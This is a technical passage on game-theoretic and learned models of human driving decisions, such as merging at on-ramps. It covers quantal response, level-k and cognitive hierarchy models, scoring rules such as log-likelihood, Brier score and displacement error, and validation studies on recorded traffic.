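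### Choosing better actions more often

The most common quantal response model is the logit version:

P(a) = exp(λ·U(a)) / Σ exp(λ·U(b))

U(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and the sum runs over all available actions b. The precision parameter λ sets how strongly choice depends on payoff. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the choice approaches the best response.

With two actions, only the difference in payoff matters. For the merging driver, going is worth 7q − 5 more than waiting, where q is again the probability that the through car yields, so

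P(merging car goes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7q − 5)))

If p is the probability that the merging car goes, the same steps for the through driver give

P(through car yields) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7p − 2)))

If the merging driver thinks the through driver is equally likely to yield or hold, going is worth 1.5 less than waiting. The merging driver then goes with probability 0.18 when λ = 1 and about 0.01 when λ = 3.

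Under logit choice, unlike in the mixed equilibrium, a driver's own payoffs also affect how likely that driver is to go. If the reward for a successful merge rises from 2 to 4, the merging driver in this example goes with probability 0.38 instead of 0.18.

The formula above can be derived by adding a random shock to the payoff of each action and assuming the driver chooses the action with the highest total. If the shocks are drawn independently from an extreme-value distribution, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, which gives the formula. At λ = 1, that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.8, which is large compared with payoffs that range from −4 to 2.

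λ has no meaning apart from the payoff scale, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. In Sarkar's right-turn example, all the payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the turning driver thinks the other driver is equally likely to choose each of three actions. At λ = 1, the turning driver proceeds 19% of the time, although proceeding has a payoff of −1 against two of those actions. At λ = 5, this falls to 1%. An estimate of λ from one driving study can't be used in another unless both define payoffs in the same way.

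The shocks could be errors of perception that change from moment to moment, or lasting differences between drivers. We can't separate the two using a recording that shows each driver once, but we need to separate them to run a simulation. Suppose the merging driver's situation stays the same for 5 seconds. If the simulator draws one shock per driver, 18% merge. If it draws a new one every half second and each driver merges the first time merging has the higher payoff, about 87% merge.

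### Reasoning a limited number of steps

The logit formula still needs a value for q, the merging driver's belief about the through driver. Level-k models build this belief from a simple starting rule. A level-0 driver ignores other drivers' reasoning and, in the standard version, picks an action at random. A level-1 driver responds to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on.

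If level-0 drivers choose each action half the time and λ = 1, the level-1 merging driver is the one above, who goes with probability 0.18. The level-1 through driver expects the merging car to go half the time and yields with probability 0.82. The level-2 merging driver expects the through driver to yield with that probability, so going is worth 7 × 0.82 − 5, or about 0.72, more than waiting, and this driver goes with probability 0.67.

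Each further step of reasoning reverses the prediction again. A level-3 merging driver goes with probability 0.06 and a level-4 merging driver with probability 0.83, so the level a modeller assigns matters as much as the payoffs.

Stahl and Wilson's model from 1994, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, mixes the levels into one forecast. Writing QBR(s; λ) for the logit response to an opponent who plays s,

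level 0: π₀ = 1 / (number of actions)

level 1: π₁ = QBR(π₀; λ₁)

level 2: π₂ = QBR(QBR(π₀; λ₁₍₂₎); λ₂)

forecast: α₀π₀ + α₁π₁ + α₂π₂

Each π gives the action probabilities of players at that level, and players always respond to their opponent's probabilities. The α's are the shares of people at each level and add up to 1. The extra parameter λ₁₍₂₎ is the precision that level-2 players believe level-1 players have, and this belief can be wrong. The model has five free parameters.

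Suppose 20% of drivers are level-0, 50% level-1 and 30% level-2, and every λ is 1. The forecast probability of going is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.67, or about 0.39. What level-2 drivers do depends heavily on their beliefs about level-1 drivers, and those beliefs can't be observed in a trajectory. If level-2 drivers wrongly believed that level-1 drivers had a precision of 0.5, they would expect less yielding and go with probability 0.44 instead of 0.67.

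Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let each player respond to all the lower levels together. The share of people who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A step-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below but assumes that nobody reasons k steps or more. Everyone above step 0 chooses the best response without error, so the probabilities come from the mix of people. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ of about 1.5 fitted many laboratory games.

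In the merging game with τ = 1.5, step-1 merging drivers wait. Step-2 drivers believe that 40% of through drivers choose at random and 60% always yield, so they expect the through driver to yield 80% of the time, and they go. Higher-step drivers expect some through drivers to hold, so they wait. The merging car therefore goes with probability 0.36, of which 0.11 comes from step-0 drivers and 0.25 from step-2 drivers.

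The random step-0 players also solve the zero-probability problem, because with m actions they give every action a probability of at least f(0)/m, which here is 0.11. This minimum is useful in a laboratory game but high for traffic, where far fewer than 11% of drivers would pull out into a car beside them.

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki object to such elementary starting rules for driving because it isn't clear why drivers would limit themselves to these. Their own level-0 driver switches between waiting and proceeding. An accommodating driver waits as long as some way of waiting is safe enough, and otherwise proceeds. A non-accommodating driver proceeds as long as some way of proceeding is safe enough, and otherwise waits. The starting rule can change the predicted probabilities a lot. If level-0 through drivers always hold speed, a natural reading of "ignores other people's reasoning", the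 level-1 merging driver goes with probability 0.007 instead of 0.18.

### When both drivers' probabilities must agree

In level-k models, at least some players have wrong beliefs about the others. Quantal response equilibrium keeps the errors but makes the beliefs correct. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, define it as a fixed point, in which each player's probabilities are a quantal response to the other's. In the merging game, both equations must hold at once:

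p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7q − 5))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(7p − 2)))

With λ = 1 they have three solutions. The merging driver goes with probability 0.02, 0.36 or 0.87, and the through driver yields with probability 0.13, 0.64 or 0.98. The table lists them alongside the other models.

| Model | Merging driver goes | Through driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1, λ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Level-2, λ = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
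| Level-3, λ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1, low solution | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1, middle solution | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Quantal response equilibrium, λ = 1, high solution | 0.87 | 0.98 |

So adding noise has made the equilibria's extreme or strange probabilities more believable, but there are still three equilibria. The level-k answers are related to these equilibria, since the odd levels approach 0.02 and the even levels approach 0.87 as k grows.

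This game has only one solution when λ is below about 0.6, which suggests a way to choose among the solutions at higher λ. The method starts at λ = 0, where both drivers choose at random, and follows the solution continuously as λ rises. This path is called the principal branch, and Wright and Leyton-Brown follow standard practice in using it. McKelvey and Palfrey show that in almost all games the logit version selects a single Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the principal branch reaches in two-by-two coordination games.

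The merging game is one of the exceptions, because its two pure equilibria are exactly balanced. The principal branch runs between them, giving 0.36 at λ = 1 and approaching the mixed equilibrium as λ grows. A small change to the payoffs upsets this balance. At λ = 1, the branch gives 0.88 if the through driver's penalty for a near-collision is 5 instead of 4, and 0.02 if it is 3. Nobody can estimate the penalty that precisely from traffic recordings, so this rule's unique answer is not dependable when a merge is closely balanced.

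Specifying who moves first also gives a single prediction. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends quantal response equilibrium to games played in sequence, where players respond to moves they have seen. If the merging driver leads and λ = 1, the through driver yields with probability 0.99 after seeing the car go and 0.12 after seeing it wait. The merging driver anticipates this and goes with probability 0.75. If the through driver leads, the merging driver goes with probability 0.23. Unlike the Stackelberg prediction without errors, these probabilities allow either outcome, but they still depend on which driver the modeller chooses as leader.

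### Trembles, errors around Nash, and differences between drivers

The simplest way to avoid zero probabilities is a tremble. With some probability ε, the player abandons the predicted action and picks one at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown apply this to Nash equilibrium:

P(a) = (1 − ε) · P_Nash(a) + ε / (number of actions)

With ε = 0.2, the merging driver goes with probability 0.90, 0.33 or 0.10, depending on the equilibrium. One common level-k model also uses trembles, with a separate error rate for each level above 0. Its players ignore each other's errors when forming beliefs.

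The probability of a tremble doesn't depend on how bad the mistake is, so a driver is as likely to tremble into a near-collision as into a lane change that saves a second less than expected. Nash equilibrium with quantal errors makes worse mistakes less likely. It assumes that the other driver plays the equilibrium exactly and applies the logit formula to the resulting payoffs. In the merging game with λ = 1, it gives 0.88 for go/yield and 0.01 for wait/hold. At the mixed equilibrium both actions have the same payoff, so it gives 0.50 whatever λ is. The model takes little compute because it has no second fixed point to find, but the modeler still has to choose among equilibria. It also assumes that drivers make errors but don't expect others to.

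Probabilities can also come entirely from differences between drivers, without anyone making a mistake. Suppose every merging driver expects the other driver to yield half the time and chooses the best response, but the penalty drivers assign to a near-collision varies evenly from 0 to 8. Going beats waiting only for drivers whose penalty is below 1, so one in eight goes. Khakpour and colleagues similarly draw driver parameters from a population for continuous games.

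Drivers might also differ in how precisely they choose. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, give each player a different responsiveness to payoffs. In one version of their model, players know the true mix of responsiveness. In the other, they systematically underestimate how responsive the others are, and the cognitive hierarchy model is a special case of this version.

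The best evidence on which of these models predicts people comes from laboratory experiments. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared the models on 13,863 individual choices, using tenfold cross-validation across games, repeated ten times. Quantal level-k predicted best overall. Nash equilibrium with trembles did worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten original datasets.

Although quantal level-k predicted well, some of its best-fitting parameter values did not match their intended meaning, and a simpler model that combined quantal response with the cognitive hierarchy did better. For the original cognitive hierarchy, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated τ at between 0.51 and 0.59, not 1.5. In the merging game, step-2 drivers go only if τ is above 0.75. At 0.55, only drivers who choose at random go, and the overall probability of going is 0.29.

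It is an open question how much of this carries over to the road, where drivers aren't given a table of payoffs. Encouragingly, *Behavioural models explaining and predicting transparent negotiations* (Markkula, He and colleagues, 2023) reports that behavioural game models outperformed conventional ones for meetings between vehicles and pedestrians.

### Can quantal response equilibrium be wrong?

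*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response equilibrium predicts nothing if the modeller can choose the shocks freely, because it can then fit any behaviour in which every action has a positive probability. In any game with a finite number of players and actions, there are shocks averaging zero that make such behaviour an equilibrium. This holds even if the shocks must be independent across a player's actions, or alternatively if they must have the same distribution for each action. A researcher has to assume more than either of these to constrain the model.

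The merging game shows how easy it is. Suppose researchers observe that 90% of merging drivers go and 50% of through drivers yield. When through drivers yield half the time, going is worth 1.5 less than waiting, so most merging drivers are choosing the worse action. But if the payoff to going also includes a random shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages zero, exactly 90% go, because +2 outweighs the difference of 1.5. For the through driver, yielding is worth 4.3 more than holding when 90% of merging cars go. A shock to holding of +5 or −5, with equal chances, makes exactly half of them hold. The model matches both observed rates exactly but doesn't explain them, because the shocks were chosen to produce those rates.

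The logit version can't fit every pattern of behavior. If through drivers yield half the time, it requires merging drivers to go less than half the time, whatever the value of λ. Haile and colleagues accept that the logit form restricts the possible outcomes, severely in some games and slightly in others. They recommend that researchers simulate the range of outcomes their own version of the model allows before treating a good fit as evidence.

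Their result also implies that researchers can't infer unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game, because known payoffs put no limit on that behaviour. Haile and colleagues consider this of little importance for experiments, because experimenters set the payoffs themselves. But researchers who study drivers don't know the payoffs and want to estimate them, often together with λ. Sarkar similarly complains that the error term in driver models can become a "catch all" for any departure from equilibrium, including departures caused by wrong payoffs or a wrong theory of reasoning.

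Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of the objection. They agree with the mathematics but argue that sensible restrictions are easy to state. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, four conditions hold:

- **Interiority:** every action has a probability above zero.
- **Continuity:** small changes in expected payoffs don't make the probabilities jump.
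- **Responsiveness:** if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

These conditions rule out many outcomes without fixing the shape of the shocks. In one of their examples, only 16.7% of all possible outcomes are consistent with them. In the merging game, monotonicity means that the merging driver goes more than half the time if and only if q is above 5/7, and the through driver yields more than half the time if and only if p is above 2/7. About a third of all pairs of p and q satisfy both conditions. The invented observation of 90% going and 50% yielding violates the first, so it would count against the model.

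Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behaviour across several games while assuming that the distribution of shocks stays the same. If drivers choose between going and waiting, the share who go must not fall when going becomes more attractive relative to waiting, given what the other drivers actually do. Merges with different gaps could serve as the different games. The assumption about shocks is the weak point, since people may make larger errors when more is at stake. Haile and colleagues note that most experimental studies estimate a new λ for each set of payoffs, which drops the restriction that would make the test informative.

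*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) turns this idea into a formal test that needs no particular formula for the shocks. According to the 2016 version of the paper, the test does assume that players are risk-neutral, that the shocks have the same distribution in every game, and that all the data come from a single equilibrium. A rejection could mean that any one of these assumptions is wrong.

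The single-equilibrium assumption is doubtful for traffic. Suppose drivers at an on-ramp have λ = 1. Half of the pairs play the high solution in the table, perhaps because the merging car is slightly ahead, and half play the low one. In the pooled data, merging cars go 44% of the time and through cars yield 56% of the time. A quantal response equilibrium fits these averages perfectly, but with λ = 0.21, so the drivers look about a fifth as precise as they are.

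The fitted model also overestimates how often both drivers press on, which is the dangerous outcome. It treats the two drivers' choices as independent, so it predicts that both press on in 0.44 × 0.44 of encounters, about 20%. In this example, both do so in 1.4%. Detecting this error requires counting the joint outcomes, because the separate frequencies for merging and through cars don't reveal it.

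### Learned models and their distributions

Models that learn from recorded traffic produce probabilities without using payoffs or equilibria. Many are multimodal, meaning they output several possible futures for a vehicle, usually as trajectories, each with a probability. The probability of going is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that enter the motorway before the through car. The same kind of model can also move the cars in a simulator.

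Markkula and colleagues describe the trade-off. Models with explicit mechanisms, including games, are easier to interpret but scale poorly to complicated real scenes. Learned models handle such scenes better, but they are black boxes and are not guaranteed to capture the parts of an interaction that matter to people.

The pooling mistake can also occur in learned models. A model trained to forecast each car separately might correctly give the merging car a 44% chance of going and the through car a 44% chance of holding. If a simulator then draws their trajectories independently, neither car will give way in the same 20% of encounters. Avoiding this requires a joint forecast, with a probability for each *pair* of trajectories.

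## Scoring a prediction of human driving

The merging game gives several forecasts of the same decision, so a researcher needs a score to choose between them. Suppose a camera records ten merging drivers who face the same gap at the same speeds, and six go while four wait. This hypothetical example shows how much the ranking of models depends on the score.

### Ten merges, five forecasts

The first forecast, from a game solved for a single action, gives "go" a probability of 1. The level-1 and level-2 drivers from the previous section go with probabilities 0.18 and 0.67. A coin flip gives 0.5, and the observed frequency of "go" is 0.6.

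Accuracy is the share of cases in which the driver took the action that the model rated most likely. Log-likelihood uses all the probabilities. For the level-1 forecast it is

6 · ln(0.182) + 4 · ln(0.818) ≈ −11.01

The Brier score compares the forecast probability of each action with the outcome, which is 1 for the action the driver chose and 0 for the others. It adds the squared differences over the actions and averages the sums over the cases, and lower is better. With two possible actions, a forecast of 50% for each scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in every case.

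The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a charge for complexity:

AIC = 2k − 2 · (log-likelihood)

Here k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and a lower score is again better. The level-k forecasts assume λ = 1 rather than fitting it, so only the observed frequency has a fitted parameter.

| Forecast | Probability of going | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Brier score | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
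| Certain of "go" | 1 | 60% | −∞ | 0.80 | ∞ |
| Level-1 | 0.18 | 40% | −11.01 | 0.83 | 22.03 |
| Level-2 | 0.67 | 60% | −6.85 | 0.49 | 13.70 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 50% on average | −6.93 | 0.50 | 13.86 |
| Observed frequency | 0.60 | 60% | −6.73 | 0.48 | 15.46 |

Three of the forecasts have the same accuracy, although one of them rules out something that four drivers did. For this reason, Wright and Leyton-Brown score models by likelihood instead of accuracy.

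The log-likelihood of level-2 is only 0.08 higher than that of the coin flip, so the ten observations are about 9% more probable under level-2, which is far too small a difference to choose between them. The observations are 59 times more probable under the coin flip than under level-1, so even ten cases are fairly strong evidence against level-1.

The observed frequency has the best log-likelihood because it was fitted to the same ten cases. No forecast that gives all ten drivers the same probability could do better. The AIC penalizes this fitting, which puts the observed frequency behind the coin flip. A modeller could also fit the level-2 model to these cases. With a λ of about 0.85 it predicts 60%, so its log-likelihood and AIC would equal those of the observed frequency. A single situation therefore can't validate a game with one fitted parameter. The game has to predict other merges,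 with other gaps and speeds, using the same λ.

The AIC also treats the cases as independent. If an analyst entered each merge seven times, as can happen when every second of a recording counts as a decision, every log-likelihood would be multiplied by seven while the penalty per parameter stayed at 2. The observed frequency would then have a better AIC than the coin flip, even though the data included no additional drivers.

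### What a good score should do

These scores disagree, and d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, try to settle the matter by stating what any score should do. They work with losses, for which lower is better, and call one forecast closer than another only if it is at least as close on every action and strictly closer on some. They have five requirements:

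- On a given set of data, a forecast closer to the observed frequencies has a lower loss.
- On average over new data, a forecast closer to the true probabilities has a lower loss.
- The loss depends only on the observed frequencies, so the number and order of the cases make no difference.
- If the forecast stays the same and the data move closer to it, the loss falls.
- A forecast that matches the observed frequencies exactly has a loss of zero.

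The error rate, which is 1 minus the average probability given to what happened, fails all of these except the third. In the merging example, a forecast that is certain of "go" has an error rate of 0.40, while a forecast that matches the observed frequency has an error rate of 0.48. A model can therefore lower its error rate by exaggerating how likely the most common action is.

Mean absolute error, the summed absolute difference between forecast and observed frequencies, can favor a wrong forecast over the true probability. If two thirds of all drivers go and a researcher observes ten of them, a forecast of 0.7 has a lower expected error (0.235) than a forecast of two thirds (0.243).

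Negative log-likelihood fails the third requirement, because it doubles if a second group of ten drivers splits six to four like the first. Dividing by the number of cases gives the cross-entropy and removes this problem, but cross-entropy and the Brier score both fail the last two requirements. A forecast that 60% of drivers will go is a perfect match when six of ten go, and its Brier score is 0.48. If nine of ten go, the forecast is clearly wrong, yet its score improves to 0.36. A researcher who sees only a Brier score of 0.48 can't tell whether the model has room to improve.

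Another common loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's cross-entropy minus that of a perfect forecast, so a perfect forecast scores zero. It is still infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to something that happened. d'Eon and colleagues give an example in which 100 people choose among three actions: 1 takes the first, 19 the second and 80 the third. A forecast of 0%, 20% and 80% is almost right, but its loss is infinite, the same as for a forecast of 0%, 100% and 0%.

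The squared L2 error, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and observed frequencies, is the only common loss that meets all five requirements. In the merging example, it is 0 for the observed frequency, 0.01 for level-2, 0.02 for the coin flip, 0.32 for the certain forecast and 0.35 for level-1. The certain forecast therefore beats level-1 on this score, although it is infinitely worse on log-likelihood. Similar reversals occur with real people. In one laboratory game, Nash equilibrium ranked above two behavioural models on error rate, between them on squared L2 error, and last on the likelihood-based losses.

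Leyton-Brown and Wright, two of the four authors, had scored their own models by likelihood ten years earlier. All four still accept such scores for fitting a model and object only to reporting them as measures of its quality.

Whether an infinite penalty is appropriate depends on the model's purpose. A simulator that rules out drivers who wait has a serious fault, so a heavy penalty seems right. An infinite penalty is less useful because it scores a model with one small omission as badly as a model that is wrong about everything.

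The argument for the squared L2 error also depends on seeing many people in the same situation, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory. In real traffic, no two merges are identical. With one driver per situation, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, and the squared L2 error is the same as the Brier score. An analyst can group similar merges, but the result then depends on the grouping. For recorded traffic, log-likelihood and the Brier score remain the practical choices, provided that readers look at the differences between models, not the values themselves. In the table, differences in Brier score are the same as differences in squared L2 error, because every Brier score is exactly 0.48 higher than the corresponding squared L2 error.

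### Errors in metres

Researchers usually score trajectory predictions in metres. At each moment, the displacement error is the straight-line distance between the predicted and recorded positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is its mean over the forecast, and the final displacement error (FDE) is its value at the end. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared distance, so large errors count for more than they do in the ADE.

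Suppose that after 5 seconds the six drivers who went have travelled 90 m and the four who waited have travelled 70 m. Predicting 90 m for everyone gives errors of 0 m for six drivers and 20 m for four, so the average error is 8 m and the RMSE is 12.6 m. Predicting the mean, 82 m, gives an average error of 9.6 m and an RMSE of 9.8 m. The 82 m prediction has the lower RMSE even though nobody drove that distance, and calibrating a model on squared error also favours it. If the through car is about 80 m along at that moment, the 82 m forecast has the two cars overlapping.

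Like the error rate, the average error favours predicting the more common action for everyone. If five drivers go and five wait, predicting 70 m, 80 m or 90 m for all ten gives the same average error of 10 m.

Models that output several candidate trajectories avoid the averaging problem, but they are usually scored by minimum ADE and minimum FDE, which use only the candidate closest to the actual trajectory. A model that outputs both 70 m and 90 m has an error of zero for all ten drivers, even if it gives "go" a probability of 1%. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) warns that a model can also get a deceptively low error by producing more candidates.

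Training a model on the closest candidate distorts its probabilities too. Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, prove that the model learns approximately the square root of the true probability density. Where real drivers are nine times as concentrated in one place as in another, the model's predictions are only about three times as concentrated, so it predicts unusual behaviour too often. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) reports this criticism but still uses the closest candidate so that its results can be compared with those on standard datasets.

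Some benchmarks do score the probabilities. The Argoverse 2 dataset uses a score called brier-minFDE, which Rahmani and colleagues define as the final error of the closest candidate plus (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gave that candidate. In the merging example, a model that offers both distances with probabilities of 60% and 40% scores 0.24 on average, and a model that gives "go" 1% scores 0.59. But the second term can never exceed 1, so a completely wrong probability adds no more to the score than an extra metre of final error.

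An error in metres means little without the test conditions. The game that Khakpour and colleagues fitted to intersection traffic has a mean position error of 1.00 m on the vehicles used for calibration and 7.42 m on 96 held-out vehicles for which it had only the route.

### Comparing whole distributions

A simulator may not need to predict each driver correctly if its traffic as a whole looks right. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance measures this by comparing two cumulative distributions:

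D = max over x of |H(x) − S(x)|

H(x) is the share of the model's values at or below x, and S(x) is the same share for the recorded values. If 45% of simulated cars and 30% of real ones travel at 20 m/s or less, and the gap is no larger at any other speed, then D = 0.15. With only two actions, D is the difference between the predicted and observed frequencies of going, which is 0.42 for level-1 and 0.07 for level-2.

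Researchers often turn this distance into a statistical test. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) compares a model's action probabilities with recorded actions and calls the comparison "successful" if the test does not reject the model at the 5% level. A test can fail to reject a model because the model is good or because there is too little data. *Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (2019) acknowledges that if a driver was in a given situation only once, the test cannot reject even a model that picks actions at random.

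The level-3 merging driver from the previous section goes with probability 0.06. If the recording has only one driver in that situation and that driver goes, the result has a 6% chance under the model, just above the 5% threshold. The comparison therefore counts as a success even though the model gave the observed action a very low probability. More data makes the test stricter, so the models tested on the least data can have the highest success rates.

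The distance also doesn't depend on which drivers went. Suppose the six drivers who went had large gaps and the four who waited had small ones. A model that doesn't use the gaps and gives every driver a 60% chance of going matches the overall frequency exactly, so D = 0. Another model gives each driver a 95% chance of doing what that driver did. On average it predicts that 59% go, so D = 0.01, which is slightly worse. Its log-likelihood is higher, at −0.5 compared with −6.7 for the first model.

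One way to avoid this problem is to compare distributions scene by scene. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic, simulates each recorded scene 32 times with the model in control. According to Rahmani and colleagues, it then estimates the distributions of nine measures, including speed, distance to the nearest object and collisions, and scores how probable the recorded values are under those distributions.

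### Do low errors mean human-like driving?

*Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models with low errors also behave like people. It trained three models on the NGSIM recordings of two American motorways, I-80 and US-101. Each model received 3 seconds of a vehicle's past movement and predicted the next 5 seconds. A neural network that takes in the surrounding cars had an RMSE of 4.49 m after 5 seconds. A model that generated candidate trajectories and revised them to account for possible collisions had an RMSE of 5.62 m, and one that predicted each vehicle while ignoring all the others had an RMSE of 6.21 m.

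The researchers then checked whether the predictions reproduced patterns of human behaviour. At the on-ramps, they calculated which car would reach the merging point first if both kept their speed, and by how many seconds. In the recordings, a car with a clear lead nearly always went first. All three models reproduced this pattern almost perfectly, with R² above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match. Even the model that ignored other cars reproduced it, so the order in which cars merge is weak evidence that a model captures interaction. It may also be weak evidence that drivers are playing a game, at least when one car is clearly ahead.

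The models did less well at predicting when a motorway driver changes lane to make room for a merging car. The neural network, which had the lowest RMSE, predicted the fewest lane changes on both roads, as one would expect from a method that gains little by predicting a rare manoeuvre. In all three models, predicted cars also came within 0.3 m of other vehicles more often than human drivers did, though some of this is unavoidable when a predicted car is several metres off and moving among recorded cars in dense traffic.

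The paper's evidence that human drivers make room in this way is weaker. Lane changes were significantly related to a conflict with the merging car in only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on each of two roads), with a p-value of 0.037. If there were no real effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would be significant about 40% of the time. The models' failure to reproduce this pattern is therefore weak evidence against them, and the shortage of lane changes is stronger evidence.

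Models of encounters between drivers and pedestrians can also have low distance errors but get the order of crossing wrong. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), the model with the lowest average and final displacement errors (ADE and FDE) usually had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the vehicle actually went first.

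### First what the driver does, then how

In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink point out that a small sideways error can be the difference between passing a car in the next lane and hitting it. Their validation procedure therefore has two stages. The tactical stage checks which manoeuvre the model performs, and the operational stage checks how it performs the manoeuvre, using measures from research on human drivers. Runs that end in a crash or off the road fail the first stage and are not tested in the second.

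They tried the procedure on a model from an existing controller for automated vehicles. The model chooses movements that maximise a payoff for speed, lane-keeping, staying on the road and keeping away from other cars. The researchers estimated the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what drivers value from what they do. They estimated separate weights for each of 5,581 changes to the left lane from highD. The estimation failed in 2,302 cases, which left the 3,279 described earlier.

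Each fitted model then started from the same position as the driver it had been fitted to, and was given the exact future movements of the surrounding cars. Even so, it changed lane as the human had in only 40.2% of runs. It hit another vehicle in 26.7%, stayed behind the car ahead in 18.1% and left the road in 15.0%. If failed estimations also count as failures, the model reproduced 24% of the original lane changes.

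The second stage used two measures of the gap to the car ahead. The time gap is the distance divided by the following driver's speed, and the time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. During lane changes, the time gap averaged 1.05 seconds for human drivers and 0.85 for the model, a difference of about 6 m at the average speed in the data. The inverse of the time to collision, which rises as a crash gets closer, averaged 0.19 per second for humans and 0.47 for the model, or roughly 5 seconds and 2 seconds from a collision. When the model stayed in its lane, it tended to tailgate, while people drifted around a preferred gap.

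The two stages also helped to explain the crashes. A driver moving into a busy left lane gets close to other cars, and the model's payoff penalises any closeness, so the model can fit the manoeuvre only by giving collisions a low weight. With that weight, it predicts that the driver stays in the original lane, where the payoff is higher, and hits the car ahead. An average error in metres would have shown that the predictions were wrong but would not have revealed this cause.

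The case study put the model at a disadvantage by having it plan only 5 frames ahead. At highD's 25 frames a second, that is a fifth of a second, and no driver plans a lane change on that scale. The researchers acknowledge the short horizon and did not test a longer one. The first stage, however, was lenient because every recorded driver in the sample changed lane, so a model that always changes lane would have passed it perfectly. To detect that fault, the sample would need to include drivers who stayed in their lane.

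More recent models still crash too often. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) calibrated several motorway driver models and found that three neural networks crashed and left the road considerably more often than the Gipps, Krauss and Intelligent Driver models. The formulas of these older models include a safe gap, whereas a network has to learn to keep one from recordings that contain almost no crashes.

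## Tests of games over discrete manoeuvres

Games over discrete manoeuvres need to pass only the tactical stage of Siebinga's two-stage procedure, because they predict whether a driver waits or turns and describe the car's motion only roughly, if at all. Few have been tested on recordings, although their narrow predictions should make this easy. Sarkar's 2022 thesis lists fifteen earlier games for automated driving, published between 2016 and 2021. Six were tested only in simulation, five with people in a driving simulator, and one in simulation with payoffs estimated from NGSIM. Another reproduced a few selected recordings. Only two were tested in full on naturalistic data, one on lane changes and one at a roundabout, and neither allowed for drivers who choose imperfectly.

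### A two-level game at a Waterloo intersection

Sarkar and Czarnecki tried to fill this gap with recordings of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians at one busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada. They built a new game every second around each vehicle turning left or right. The thesis gives the number of games as 12,526, but as about 23,000 elsewhere in the same chapter. The published paper reports 43,765 decision points, perhaps because each game contains several players.

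Sarkar and Czarnecki took the two-level structure of their game from work by Fisac and colleagues on automated lane changes. On the upper level, each driver picks one of the nine manoeuvres described earlier, in one of its two versions. On the lower level, each driver picks a trajectory to carry it out. In Fisac's game, the automated car leads and the human follows. No driver obviously leads at an intersection, so Sarkar and Czarnecki let all drivers choose at once.

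The method solves the game from the bottom up. For every combination of manoeuvres, it computes the trajectories the drivers would choose and enters the resulting payoffs in a table, then solves the game in that table. The lower level uses simple rules to choose trajectories, on the theory that drivers think harder about whether to turn than about the exact path to follow.

The choice of simple rule can change which manoeuvre the model predicts. Suppose a left-turning driver can turn briskly or gently while the oncoming car holds its speed, either slightly under or slightly over the limit. With made-up payoffs, a brisk turn is worth 0.5 against the slower car and −0.3 against the faster one, and a gentle turn is worth 0.1 and −0.2. Maxmax picks the brisk turn because it has the best possible outcome, and enters 0.5 in the manoeuvre table. Maxmin picks the gentle turn because its worst outcome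 is less bad, and enters −0.2. If waiting is worth 0.45, the model predicts that the driver turns under maxmax and waits under maxmin.

The researchers also had to decide which trajectories drivers consider:

- **Single trajectory:** one typical path along the middle of the lane for each manoeuvre.
- **Bounds sampling:** nine trajectories, made from three paths and three speed profiles, including the extremes that the lane and the manoeuvre allow.
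- **Random sampling:** the typical trajectory plus random variations on it.

With a single trajectory there is nothing to choose on the lower level. The other two schemes can each use maxmax or maxmin, so there are five ways of handling trajectories. Sarkar and Czarnecki combined these with five theories of how drivers choose manoeuvres to get the 25 models in the published study. The thesis adds a sixth theory, which gives five more models.

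| Family | How drivers choose a manoeuvre | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 | By maxmax or maxmin, with errors | 10 |
| Level-1 mixture | Some as above, others by responding to level-0 drivers | 10 |
| Nash with quantal errors | Close to a pure equilibrium | 5 |
| Rule-expecting (thesis only) | By responding to others who obey the traffic rules | 5 |

Drivers in the first family of models do not reason about other people's payoffs, so these models are alternatives to the game-theoretic models as well as components of them.

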